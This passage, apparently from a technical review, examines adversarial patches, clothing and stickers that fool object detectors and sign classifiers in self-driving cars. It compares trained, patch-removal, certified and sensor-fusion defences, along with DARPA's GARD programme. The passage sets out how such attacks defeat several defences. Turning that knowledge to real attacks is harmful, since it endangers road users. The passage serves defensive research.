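A separate comparison in the paper gives PBCAT a score of 63.3 instead of 60.2 on the repeating pattern. On ordinary pictures of people, PBCAT scored 95.4, only 0.8 points below the undefended detector's 96.2.

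The middle rows complicate the lesson from the rectangle. Training on square patches alone didn't help even against square patches, while training on faint noise helped against all three attacks, even though an attacker couldn't reproduce such noise on a T-shirt. Making the training patches larger, and so more like clothing, made the detector less robust. When Li and colleagues doubled the edge length in a simpler version of the method, the score against the repeating pattern fell from 50.8 to 24.6. They suspect that a large patch hides so much of the object that the detector has too little left to learn from.

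So knowing what an attack looks like does not tell a developer how to train against it. The best result came from combining physical and digital kinds of change and using gradients to choose the patch squares. This is better evidence that studying physical attacks is a useful step than that imitating them is enough.

The gains also vary between detectors. On DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, PBCAT reached 56.8 against camouflage but only 16.8 against the repeating pattern. The physical evidence is four videos of people in adversarial clothes, in which the trained detector found the wearer in most frames. Other researchers had made those clothes without knowing about PBCAT, so the videos do not test it against an adaptive attack.

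### Finding the patch and removing it

Another approach is to clean the image before it reaches the detector, which stays unchanged. The software looks for regions that might be adversarial patches, then blurs them, blanks them out or fills them in. Some methods look for sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, others look for irregular detail, and others use a second neural network trained to recognise patches.

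*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 patch defences on 11 detectors, using 94 types of patch from 13 attacks. Without a defence, the detectors averaged 30.7 AP on people carrying patches designed to hide them. Three defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised this to about 76.

Those averages don't show some practical problems. PAD takes about 30 seconds to process a picture, and a car at 30 mph travels about 400 metres in that time. In a test with 30 printed patches and 540 photographs, it also did worse than many of the other defences because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them. NutNet takes only 71 milliseconds per picture. It was the best defence overall but only average at outlining patches, so a high score for finding patches doesn't guarantee that the detector will then see the person.

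In most of these tests, the attacker didn't know about the defence. When Zheng and colleagues added adaptive attacks, these got past several of the defences. SAC, which uses a trained network to outline patches, was easy to bypass, and PAD held up best.

Their most direct evidence for premise 4 comes from retraining three defences on their larger collection of patches and testing them on two attacks that the collection did not include. Against one of these, AdvCloak, SAC's score rose from 4.2 to 71.3 and NAPGuard's from 52.2 to 73.2, but Ad-YOLO's rose only from 18.3 to 22.4. Training on more attacks helped against new ones, at least when the attacker had not designed the patch to beat the retrained defence. *The Unseen Adversaries*, a paper from April 2026, likewise attributes slow progress on patch defences to a lack of patch datasets.

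### One set of clothes against nine defences

Most patch defences assume a fairly small patch. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed how heavily a defence can depend on this assumption. They first tested FNC, a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the network. At the usual patch size, FNC kept the detector's average precision (AP) above 53, compared with 37 for an undefended detector. When they made the patch 1.5 times as wide and designed it to beat FNC, the advantage disappeared.

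A person holding a huge board would attract attention, so the team printed the pattern on a shirt and trousers instead. They computed one pattern against three detectors at once: an undefended one, a noise-trained one and one with FNC. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. These are the shares of frames in which the detector missed them, with a pattern computed only on the undefended detector for comparison:

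| Defence | Clothes computed on the undefended detector | Clothes computed on three detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Faint-noise training | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| LGS | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Jedi | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| SAC | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 96.1% |

In a test with only the first set of clothes, noise training would have seemed to nearly solve the problem. The second set defeated all nine defences in the study, although the team had designed it against only two of them. SAC and NAPGuard had exactly the same rates as the undefended detector for every set of clothes, which suggests that they removed nothing useful.

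The trial had only two wearers, and Zhang and colleagues don't give a miss rate for the same people in ordinary clothes. In simulation, though, most of the detectors still worked well when the clothes had random patterns, so clothing in general is unlikely to explain the result.

### Looking for contrast at several scales

Zhang and others from the same laboratory then built Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD) with clothing in mind. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes the defence, which relies on the observation that adversarial patterns usually have stronger local contrast than ordinary surfaces.

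ASD measures contrast with a wavelet transform, which compares neighbouring pixels, then larger neighbouring blocks, and so on. At the finest scale, for a square of four grey pixels with $a$ and $b$ above $c$ and $d$, one of the three measurements is

$$D = \frac{a+b-c-d}{2}$$

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a square with two upper pixels of 0.6 and two lower pixels of 0.4 gives $D = 0.2$. This is above ASD's threshold of 0.17, so ASD would flag a region full of such squares. Values of 0.52 and 0.48 give $D = 0.04$ and would pass. The software blurs the regions it flags and sends the image to a noise-trained detector, which is supposed to handle the faint patterns that get through.

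The team tried three adaptive attacks on a square patch. One followed the gradient through the whole defence, one also penalised contrast, and one kept all the patch's pixels within a narrow range of greys. The combined defence scored at least 88.0 AP against all three. It scored 62.0 against a larger patch on a T-shirt, 70.1 against the repeating clothing pattern and 54.6 against camouflage. Averaging these three scores with the 88.0 for the square patch gives 68.7, compared with 47.0 for the best earlier defence, which was also combined with noise training.

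The theoretical argument for the combination has a gap. Zhang and colleagues prove that a small change to the pixels can only cause a small change in contrast. They conclude that an attacker who keeps the contrast low must be changing the pixels only slightly, but this is the converse of what they proved and doesn't follow from it. A large block of plain colour changes every pixel beneath it and has no contrast except at its edges. The attack that penalised contrast tried patterns of this kind with little success, so the gap may not matter much in practice.

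The tests of ASD also leave out the pattern that did the most damage in the earlier study. That pattern, in which a computer could set every pixel on the clothes freely, cut a noise-trained detector to 6 AP in simulation. The tests used only repeating patterns and camouflage, which restrict the attacker more. PBCAT's main tests omit the unrestricted pattern too.

### Comparing cameras and frames

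A car usually has several cameras with overlapping views, and each records many frames per second. If someone interferes with the pictures, the views may no longer match each other or the previous frame. In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to detect this by comparing the left, centre and right cameras at two successive moments. The network labels the scene as normal or as one of three attacks.

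One attack uses sound to disrupt the camera's stabiliser and blur the picture, another uses electromagnetic interference to produce coloured stripes, and a third digitally adds faint patterns that make detectors report objects that aren't there. In the CARLA simulator, continuous blurring cut the driving score of an agent called Transfuser from 100 to 0.13. The new network then labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly.

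The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the network had trained on the same three attacks and only the route was new. Nobody knows how it would respond to a fourth kind of attack. For comparison, Sahu and colleagues tried a method that learns what normal pictures look like without seeing any attack. It recognised all the blurred pictures, but it labelled nearly all the normal ones, and all those with ghost objects, as electromagnetic interference. Knowing the attacks therefore made a large difference, which supports premise 4 in one way.

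Stickers would probably be hard to catch with a defence that looks for inconsistencies between cameras or frames. A sticker is part of a real object, so it appears in the right place in every camera and moves with the sign from frame to frame, which may leave nothing inconsistent to detect. Comparing the camera with LiDAR is more promising against stickers, although the altered traffic cone fooled both.

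The team did not try an adaptive attack. They assume the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and argue that beating it would require sound or radio signals too precise to produce in a noisy street. That may be right for the sound and radio attacks, but the argument doesn't cover the digital attack.

An alarm must also trigger a response, such as a safe stop, which the team leaves for future work. False alarms would then matter a great deal. The network raised none in 1,780 normal samples, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.17%. At 20 frames per second, that rate could mean about two false alarms a minute.

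### Why so many defences failed

Researchers have good reason to distrust a defence that has withstood only its inventors' own attacks. According to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, one of them written with Anish Athalye, showed that 18 defences were less robust than first reported.

That joint paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), explains a common cause. Most attacks follow the gradient, so a defence that makes the gradient useless will stop them even if the network is as easy to fool as before. Rounding every pixel to a few brightness levels has this effect, because a tiny change to a pixel usually disappears after rounding. An attacker can defeat this defence by calculating the gradient as if rounding left the picture unchanged. Of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, seven relied on gradients being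 useless for this or a similar reason.

Researchers then began testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, but these tests still missed weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 more defences, all from papers that had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy worked on all 13, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each must be tailored to the defence.

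This history is a reason for caution about PAD. Zheng and colleagues say that PAD resists attack because it uses a large segmentation model that makes useful gradients hard to obtain, and that another defence, DIFFender, resists attack because of its randomness. These explanations address why a particular attack failed, but they don't rule out a better one.

ASD's results also show another warning sign, which Gilmer and colleagues call "hardness inversion". This is when a defence seems to do better against a stronger attacker, normally because the stronger attack failed to find the best solution. Without noise training, ASD scored 71.7 against an attacker who could use any pixel values and 58.8 against one restricted to a narrow range of greys. The unrestricted attacker could have used the same greys, so that attack evidently missed a better solution. The team rightly reports the lower figure,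 but the true worst case may be lower still, and the combined defence's may also be below its reported 88.0.

Adversarial training has a better record partly because it is easier to test. It adds no step that hides the gradient, so an ordinary attack on the finished network is already a fairly serious test.

For premise 4, these failures show that defenders need people who are good at attacking. But most of the broken defences dealt with small digital changes, so their failure doesn't show that the attacks must be physical. The clothing experiment comes closer to showing this, because defences that had done well against small square patches failed when the attack covered a whole body.

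### Do newer models resist patches unaided?

Premise 4 would be much weaker if newer networks resisted patches without special training. The comparison by Zheng and colleagues gives mixed evidence on this. Without any defence, successive versions of the YOLO detector scored higher on people carrying patches, from 21.7 AP for version 2 to 65.1 for version 7. But DDETR, a transformer-based detector that is also newer than YOLO v2, had the lowest score of all, 4.6, so a newer design doesn't guarantee more resistance. Patches developed mainly on older YOLO versions may also work best against those versions.

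Large multimodal models, which handle both pictures and text, might be more robust because they learn from far more varied data. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé used such models in a training method that made small sign classifiers more resistant to RP2 bars without any adversarial examples. Its success counts against the claim that nobody can build resilient algorithms without studying physical attacks, but the test was not adaptive. Burbano and colleagues did compute a patch with full access to a multimodal model, and it rarely worked at an inconspicuous size. However, they tried only one kind of patch on one task, and the history of broken defences suggests that a first attempt is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

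## Proofs of resistance to patches and corrupted sensors

The proof behind a certified defence covers every attack within a stated limit, whereas an experiment covers only the attacks that somebody tried. The proof for randomized smoothing limits the overall size of the change, which suits stickers poorly because they make a large change in a small area. Other proofs suit physical attacks better because they limit the area of the picture that the attacker can alter or the number of sensors the attacker can corrupt.

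### Early bounds on what a patch can do

Most certified patch defences assume that the attacker controls one square region of the image. The attacker can put the square anywhere and fill it with any pixel values, and may know everything about the defence.

The first proof of resistance to patches used interval bound propagation. This method lets every pixel in the patch take any value from black to white and calculates the lowest and highest values each neuron could then reach. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, no patch in that position can change the answer. Training a network to pass this test takes a lot of computation, and Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, report that the method works only for small networks and small pictures. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, such a network labelled 47.8% of unaltered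 pictures correctly. For 30.8% of pictures, the method proved that the label would stay correct under any patch covering 2.4% of the picture.

PatchGuard, a later defence, uses a network in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the picture. A small patch can corrupt only a few features, and a cautious method of combining them limits the damage. However, restricting features to small parts of the picture makes the network worse at recognising objects. On ImageNet, PatchGuard labelled 54.6% of ordinary pictures correctly and certified 26.0% against a patch covering 2% of the picture, while a modern undefended network labelled 84.8% of ordinary pictures correctly.

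### How PatchCleanser finds the right answer

PatchCleanser works with any classifier because it alters only the picture. If a blank square, called a mask, hides the whole patch, the attacker can no longer influence the classifier's answer. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so PatchCleanser tries masks in many positions.

For a picture $n$ pixels wide, a patch $p$ pixels wide and $k$ mask positions along each axis, the distance $g$ between neighbouring masks and the mask width $m$ are

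$$g = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + g - 1$$

For a 224-pixel picture, a 32-pixel patch (2% of the area) and six mask positions per axis, $g$ is 193/6 rounded up, which is 33, and $m$ is 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with a shorter last step to keep the mask inside the picture. A patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 63, so it just fits under the first mask, and a patch that starts one pixel later fits under the second. Six positions on each axis make 36 masks, and at least one of them fully covers the patch in each of its 37,249 possible positions.

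The program then follows three steps:

1. It applies each of the 36 masks in turn and classifies the results. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it looks at each mask whose answer differs from the most common one. It leaves that mask in place, adds each of the 36 masks as a second one and classifies again. If every answer matches the one from the first mask, it returns that answer.
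3. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the most common answer from the first step.

Suppose a sticker makes a classifier label a stop sign "speed limit 45". The program applies 36 masks to the picture, one at a time, and only one of them hides the sticker. The classifier labels that masked picture "stop" and the other 35 "speed limit 45". Because "stop" is the minority label, the program adds second masks to that picture, one at a time. The sticker is already hidden, so each new picture shows an ordinary stop sign with up to two blank squares, and the classifier labels them all "stop". The program therefore returns "stop" rather than the majority label.

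The attacker could design the sticker so that some other mask gives "yield", hoping that this minority answer passes the test instead. It can't pass, because one of the second masks hides the sticker and changes the answer to "stop", so the answers don't all match.

### The two-mask proof

This reasoning requires the classifier to label the unaltered picture correctly under every possible pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 630 distinct pairs, plus 36 cases in which both masks are in the same place, so the program has to check 666 masked pictures. If all 666 labels are correct, the defence returns the correct label whatever the patch looks like.

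To prove this, Xiang and colleagues show that the program can't return a wrong answer at any of its three steps. A wrong answer can't be unanimous in the first step, because at least one mask hides the patch and gives the correct label. It can't pass the second step, because one of the second masks always hides the patch. If the most common answer in the first step is wrong, the correct label is a minority answer that passes the second step, so the program never reaches the third.

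The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker computed the patch, so knowing the defence doesn't help the attacker. The certified share is a lower bound on PatchCleanser's accuracy against patches within the limit, so researchers don't need to test it with adaptive attacks to establish a worst case.

### How many pictures have a certificate

PatchCleanser, using a vision transformer as the classifier, labelled 83.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, less than one percentage point below the same network without a defence. It certified 62.1% of the pictures against a patch covering 2% of the picture. The rest have no guarantee, though many patches would still fail against them. The certified share fell to 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide and to 20.5% for a patch half as wide as the picture.

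The check requires the correct label, so it works only on labelled test pictures. A car can't use it to determine whether the guarantee covers an unfamiliar sign. The 62.1% is an estimate of how often the defence would hold on similar pictures. *MRCert* (2026) addresses the harder task of certifying pictures after deployment, when they may already contain a patch.

The best version is also slow. It took 672 milliseconds per picture on a single graphics card, in which time a car at 30 mph travels 9 metres. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest using several processors at once or defending only some video frames, and current hardware would also be faster.

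### Road signs and their symbols

ImageNet pictures mostly show objects that remain recognisable with a piece missing. On a road sign, the only difference between two labels may be a small symbol in the middle. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser certified almost nothing on German road signs when the classifier had ordinary training:

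| Classifier and training | Ordinary signs, with defence | Certified | Signs with an adversarial patch, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
| Small network, mask-aware | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

The small network's error rate was about 3% with a mask at the edge of the sign and 50–59% with one over the centre. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test could be certified, because 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits. Mask-aware training fixes much of this by training the network on signs covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, with one near the centre half the time. The trained network presumably uses whatever part of the symbol is still visible. Saxena and colleagues don't report whether it also uses clues in the background,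 which might not be there on other roads.

The attack in the last column targeted the undefended network, so an attacker who knew about the defence might do better. For the ResNet-50, the true worst case lies between the certified 60.0% and the measured 85.7%. The defended network also made more errors on ordinary signs, misreading 6.3% of them, compared with 0.8% for the undefended network with ordinary training.

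### A higher figure and a gap in its proof

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, and 84.5% accuracy on images without a patch. Their defence uses a single round of overlapping masks, arranged so that exactly six of them hide any given patch. If all the masked images get the same label, the program returns that label. If they don't, it returns the label that appears exactly six times, or the most common label if there isn't one.

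The published proofs show that the masks hide every patch often enough, but not that the voting rule then picks the correct label, and there seems to be a simple counterexample. For the sizes used in this test, the paper's formula gives 1,176 masks. Suppose the classifier outputs "stop" for the six masks that hide a sticker completely and for a seventh that hides all but a thin strip of it, and "speed limit 45" for the other 1,169. No label appears exactly six times, so the program returns the most common one, "speed limit 45", which is wrong. An attacker would hardly need to arrange this, because a thin strip of a sticker will often fail to fool the classifier.

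Unless someone closes this gap, the 75.5% is not a reliable figure for certified accuracy. The next best figure Lyu and colleagues list is 64.9%, from a defence called MSGreedyCutout. That is only slightly above PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

A single round of masks still supports a weaker guarantee. If the classifier is right under every mask, no patch can make all the masked predictions agree on a wrong label, so any disagreement can serve as a warning. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) calls this certified detection and distinguishes it from certified recovery, which guarantees the correct label. Minority Reports, a certified detection defence, certified 74.3% of ImageNet pictures in the PatchCleanser paper's tests. Chan (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, extends such guarantees to pictures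 that the classifier gets wrong or whose masked versions get different labels.

An attacker can set off such a warning on purpose, and if a driverless car responds by stopping, a sticker can stop it.

### Certified object detectors

A detector has to find every object in a scene, so the proofs for classifiers don't carry over directly. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the two-mask method to classifiers that give one picture several labels, such as "car" and "pedestrian", but these labels don't show where the objects are. *DetectorGuard* (2021) introduced the first general method for proving that a detector will resist patches meant to hide objects. In *ObjectSeeker* (2022), Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues described a way to mask out a patch without knowing its shape, size or location and then run an ordinary detector on the masked pictures. For some objects, the proof shows that no patch within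 the threat model can hide them.

Zheng and colleagues tested both methods in their 2025 comparison of patch defences. These are the average precision scores for detecting people when each picture contained one adversarial patch:

| Defence | Certified? | YOLO v3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.2 | 43.7 |
| DetectorGuard | yes | 68.5 | 70.6 |
| ObjectSeeker | yes | 69.2 | 71.5 |
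| PAD | no | 86.6 | 84.7 |
| NutNet | no | 87.4 | 86.1 |

The uncertified defences did clearly better, but these scores are for one known attack. An attack designed to beat NutNet could lower its score by any amount, whereas ObjectSeeker's detections of certified objects would withstand any attack within the threat model. The table doesn't show how many objects are certified. Zheng and colleagues also found that the computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches, and they give no certified results for three patches.

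### Stickers outside the limits

PatchCleanser's proof assumes the defender knows roughly how large the patch can be. Overestimating does little harm. As Xiang and colleagues increased the assumed area to four times the true area, ordinary accuracy hardly changed and the share of images certified as robust fell gradually. If the patch is larger than assumed, it may not fit completely under any mask, and the guarantee no longer holds.

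The patches in these tests are small compared with those used in physical attacks. The two RP2 bars that MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé stuck on a speed-limit sign covered roughly eight times the area that Saxena and colleagues allowed for, and adversarial clothes cover most of a person.

The original stop-sign stickers also break the assumption of a single patch, because they were separate bars. PatchCleanser can handle two patches by using two masks at once, but the classifier must be right under every combination of up to four masks. With a set of 36 masks, there are 66,711 such combinations, compared with 666 for a single patch. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, PatchCleanser certified 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the picture and 45.8% against two covering 1% each. The certified share also depends on the patch's shape. Also on 500 pictures, it was 68.2% against a 1% square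 but 49.8% when the attacker could use any rectangle of that area, including a strip right across the picture.

Proofs of this kind cannot cover some small changes. For example, McAfee's piece of tape made a "35" sign look like "85". To certify that sign, a classifier would have to answer "35" even with a mask over the first digit, when nothing visible on the sign distinguishes 35 from 85. It could only guess or use another clue, such as the type of road.

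These certificates also apply to one image at a time, while a car's camera records the same sticker in hundreds of frames. A sign may have a certificate in one frame and not in the next. If the classifier receives the whole street scene, the sticker also takes up more of the image as the car approaches. A sticker that is 32 pixels wide from 20 metres away is 64 pixels wide from 10 metres, which is too large for masks designed for a 32-pixel patch.

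Networks that combine frames need a different proof. *RNN-Guard* (2023) shows that single-frame attacks are a subset of the attacks that can change every frame, so a guarantee against single-frame attacks doesn't cover the whole set. *CertVLA* (2026) describes a certified defence for robots whose model continuously turns pictures into movements. It checks whether the model's actions are consistent and calibrates the defence over whole episodes instead of single pictures.

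### Recovering the truth from corrupted sensors

Control engineers had already proved a different kind of guarantee, in which no model has to withstand the attack. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, asked when a machine can work out its true state although an attacker controls some of its sensors. They describe the machine with two equations:

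$$x^{(t+1)} = A\,x^{(t)}, \qquad y^{(t)} = C\,x^{(t)} + e^{(t)}$$

The state $x$ might consist of the distance to the car ahead and how fast that distance is shrinking. The matrix $A$ determines how the state changes over time, and $C$ determines what each sensor reads. The attack $e$ is zero for every sensor that works properly and can take any value for the others. The attacker controls at most $s$ sensors, which are unknown but stay the same over time.

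It is possible to recover the state after $T$ steps if and only if, for every $z$ other than zero,

$$\big|\,\text{supp}(Cz) \cup \text{supp}(CAz) \cup \dots \cup \text{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\,\big| > 2s$$

Here $z$ is the difference between two possible states, and the left side counts the sensors whose readings would differ between those states at some time. In other words, the state must stay observable when any $2s$ sensors are removed, meaning that the remaining readings are enough to determine it.

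The number is $2s$ because a wrong state can also fit the data if up to $s$ sensors are assumed to be corrupted. Suppose two states differ in the readings of only two sensors, and the attacker controls one of them. If the first sensor's reading matches the first state and the second sensor's reading matches the second state, two explanations fit the data equally well. Either the first state is true and the second sensor is corrupted, or the second state is true and the first sensor is corrupted.

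### Three sensors, one of them corrupted

Suppose a camera, a LiDAR and a radar all measure the distance to an obstacle 20 metres away, and an attacker who can corrupt at most one sensor makes the camera report 60 metres. The other two still report 20. Any true distance other than 20 metres would require at least two sensors to be wrong, so the distance must be 20. The condition holds because any one of the three sensors can determine the distance after the other two are removed.

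Averaging the readings would give 33.3 metres, and the attacker could shift the average as far as they liked with a more extreme reading. The rule above gives 20 metres however extreme the false reading is. With only the camera and LiDAR, the readings would be 60 and 20 metres, and nothing would show which was right.

Three sensors aren't always enough, because what they measure also matters. If the radar is replaced with a sensor that measures only how fast the gap is closing, the camera could report 60, 59 and 58 metres and the LiDAR 20, 19 and 18, and the new sensor's reading of one metre per step would agree with both. Removing the camera and the LiDAR leaves nothing that measures distance, so the condition fails.

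In general, $s$ must be less than half the number of sensors, so tolerating two corrupted sensors requires at least five in total. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all combinations of $A$ and $C$ reach this maximum, but a real machine may be one of the exceptions. They tested their method on a model of a power grid with 35 sensors, only one of which measured the angle of a generator's rotor. Without that sensor nobody could work out the state, so the grid could not tolerate even a single arbitrary attack. They assumed that this sensor was safe, and their program recovered the state in all runs with up to four corrupted sensors and in over 90% of runs with up to twelve.

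The ideal program looks for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain the readings. For a large system this search can take too long, so Fawzi and colleagues replaced it with an easier calculation that minimises the total size of the corruption. For a car with three or four sensors, the program could try every set.

### Resilience with a model that is still easy to fool

They also prove that if a controller can stabilise the machine quickly enough despite attacks on $s$ sensors, the state can also be recovered despite those attacks. An engineer can therefore separate estimation from control, recovering the state first and then passing it to an ordinary controller, without losing any resistance to attacks.

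For a car, this would mean the camera's neural network could stay as easy to fool as before. If an adversarial patch makes the network miss a parked lorry, the LiDAR and radar still measure the distance, the program rejects the camera's reading, and the car brakes. By the earlier definitions, the car is resilient even though its model is not robust.

Comparing sensors works much better for distances than for signs. LiDAR and radar can't read a speed limit, and a second camera would capture the same stickers as the first. A map can serve as another source, but if it disagrees with the camera, the disagreement doesn't show which is right. The car could stop if either one indicates a stop sign. This rule protects against attacks that hide a sign, but it makes it easier for an attacker to stop the car with a fake one.

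The mathematics also assumes a linear system and sensors without noise. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) extends the guarantees to noisy sensors. Traffic is not linear, since other drivers brake and turn when they choose, so a proof for a car would need a better model of how the scene changes.

### One object, several sensors

Fawzi and colleagues assume that the attacker always controls the same sensors, because taking one over takes much longer than the estimation. That makes sense for an attacker who breaks into sensors or their communication links one at a time. But a physical adversarial example changes the object rather than the sensors, so every sensor pointed at that object may go wrong at once.

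The guarantee can fail when a single object corrupts several sensors' readings, as with Cao and colleagues' traffic cone, which neither camera nor LiDAR detected. If a car also has a radar that detects the cone, two sensors report a clear road and one reports an obstacle. A program that assumes at most one corrupted sensor would discard the radar's reading, the only correct one, and drive on. Tolerating two corrupted sensors would require five that measure the same thing, and adding more cameras and LiDARs wouldn't help if they also failed to detect the cone.

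### What the proofs took from attack research

Researchers had shown with physical attacks that a printed patch or sticker can fool a classifier, so the patch proofs use a threat model that limits the area of the change instead of its strength. With that model, Xiang and colleagues needed no examples of attacks to prove resistance or calculate the certified share. Saxena and colleagues made their improvement by studying which masks hide a sign's symbol, also without learning from the patches themselves.

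The patch sizes have a weaker basis, because Xiang and colleagues chose 1%, 2% and 3% to match earlier papers. This makes defences easy to compare but doesn't show that real stickers are that small. Experiments with printed stickers could show how many are needed, and how large they must be, for an attack to work on a road. This direct use for physical attack research supports the modest version of premise 4.

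Secure state estimation did not draw on research on adversarial examples. Fawzi and colleagues motivate their work with the 2000 attack on a sewage system in Australia and the Stuxnet virus, both of which reached the machinery through its control systems. Their method comes from the theory of error-correcting codes. They posted it four years before Kurakin and colleagues photographed their first printed adversarial pictures, so it counts against the stronger claim that nobody can build resilient systems without studying physical attacks. But an engineer who applies their theorem must still choose $s$, and for a car with one camera, one LiDAR and one radar, the altered cone is a good reason not to assume that $s$ is 1.

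## Surveys, funding programmes and rules: what research followed

In February 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a four-year programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). The announcement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), supports the case for the programme by citing the altered stop sign that a network read as a 45 mph limit. It warns that in a real attack of this kind, a self-driving car would accelerate through the sign.

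That goes further than the experiment, in which the classifier did not control the car. Like the stop-sign team, DARPA assumed premise 3 without arguing for it and moved on to the need for defences.

### What GARD asked for

*Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA's call for proposals, set out the programme's three aims: a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and a better way to test defences. It excluded work on defences against a single attack, because earlier defences had tended to fail as soon as the attack changed.

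The GARD call describes physical attacks, such as stickers on a street sign, as "of prime importance to real systems", because a defence that only protects the image file does nothing when the attacker has changed the scene in front of the camera. Each of the programme's three phases had to include at least one test in the physical world, but the other tests could be digital or simulated.

DARPA also set numerical targets. Let $N$ be the model's accuracy without an attack, $P$ its accuracy under attack with no defence, $B$ its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and $M$ its accuracy under attack with the new one. The two main scores are

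$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P}, \qquad \text{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

DFOM, the defence figure of merit, is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers. DIBD divides that recovery by the existing defence's recovery. Suppose an attack cuts a model's accuracy from 90% to 10%, the existing defence raises it to 38% and the new one raises it to 66%. The new defence recovers 56 of the 80 lost points, so its DFOM is 0.7. The existing defence recovers 28, so the DIBD is 2.

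Those were the second-phase targets for still images. The targets were more than 0.3 and 1.3 in the first phase and more than 0.95 and 3 in the third. For sound and video, the final DIBD target was 100.

On the second score, DIBD, a new defence that recovers all of the lost accuracy gets only 2 if the existing defence already recovers half. A DIBD of 100 is possible only where the existing defence recovers 1% or less of the lost accuracy, so the targets for sound and video could be met only if existing defences were almost useless.

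The rectangle training of Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik gives a sense of how demanding the image targets were. Their attack cut accuracy on stop signs from 100% to 25%. Training on faint noise, the kind of defence that DARPA suggested as a baseline, raised it to 42.5%, and rectangle training raised it to 90.5%. These results give a DFOM of 0.87 and a DIBD of 3.7, which would pass the second phase and narrowly miss the third. But their test used 40 small cropped pictures, and DARPA wanted results on datasets at least as large as ImageNet.

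### Ready-made attacks

GARD did not allow its defence teams to invent new attacks. A separate team had to collect attacks that other people had published and adapt them to the test scenarios. GARD depended on premise 4 in that it needed a supply of published attacks to test its defences.

Tramèr and colleagues found that a serious test of a defence needs an attack tailored to it, so a defence that scores well against a ready-made collection of attacks may be much less robust than it appears.

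The collection became Armory, a testbed built by the company Two Six Technologies. According to Two Six Labs' *Welcome to Armory Testbed*, a user writes a configuration file and the software runs the defence through a set threat scenario. Two teams can therefore test their defences under the same conditions. Armory takes many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that predates GARD. GARD researchers added datasets and evaluation methods to it.

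DARPA (2021) released these tools to the public, along with a set of exercises from Google Research that addresses the weakness of ready-made attacks. Each exercise is a "test dummy", a defence based on a common idea that experts know how to break, and researchers practise by finding out why it fails. Bruce Draper, who then led GARD, compared this openness with cryptography, where systems improve because anyone may try to break them.

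### A thousand photographs of printed patches

Most earlier physical tests used a few objects that their makers photographed themselves. GARD's tools include a larger collection that nine researchers at MITRE made in 2019. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) describes this collection, which contains 1,011 photographs of 60 printed adversarial patches in public places.

The patches are meant for appearing attacks, in which a detector reports an object that isn't there. The ten target objects include a person, a cat and a suitcase. The team computed a round and a square patch for each object against each of three detectors (Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet), for a total of 60. They used expectation over transformation, with random positions, sizes and rotations, and printed the patches about 10 inches wide on matt card.

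Twenty volunteers then took the photographs on their phones. Each received three randomly chosen patches and had to photograph them in at least five places, from various distances and angles. The volunteers had no reason to look for the angle that worked best, so their pictures are closer to what a passing camera would record than those from most earlier tests. The card is bent in a quarter of the pictures.

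A patch counted as successful if the detector reported an object there with more than 30% confidence. The reported box had to overlap the patch and could be at most twice its size, so that a bench under the patch would not count. For comparison, the team also pasted the patches digitally into ordinary photographs. These are the success rates for patches tested on the detector they were computed for:

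| Detector | Intended object, pasted | Intended object, photographed | Any object, pasted | Any object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

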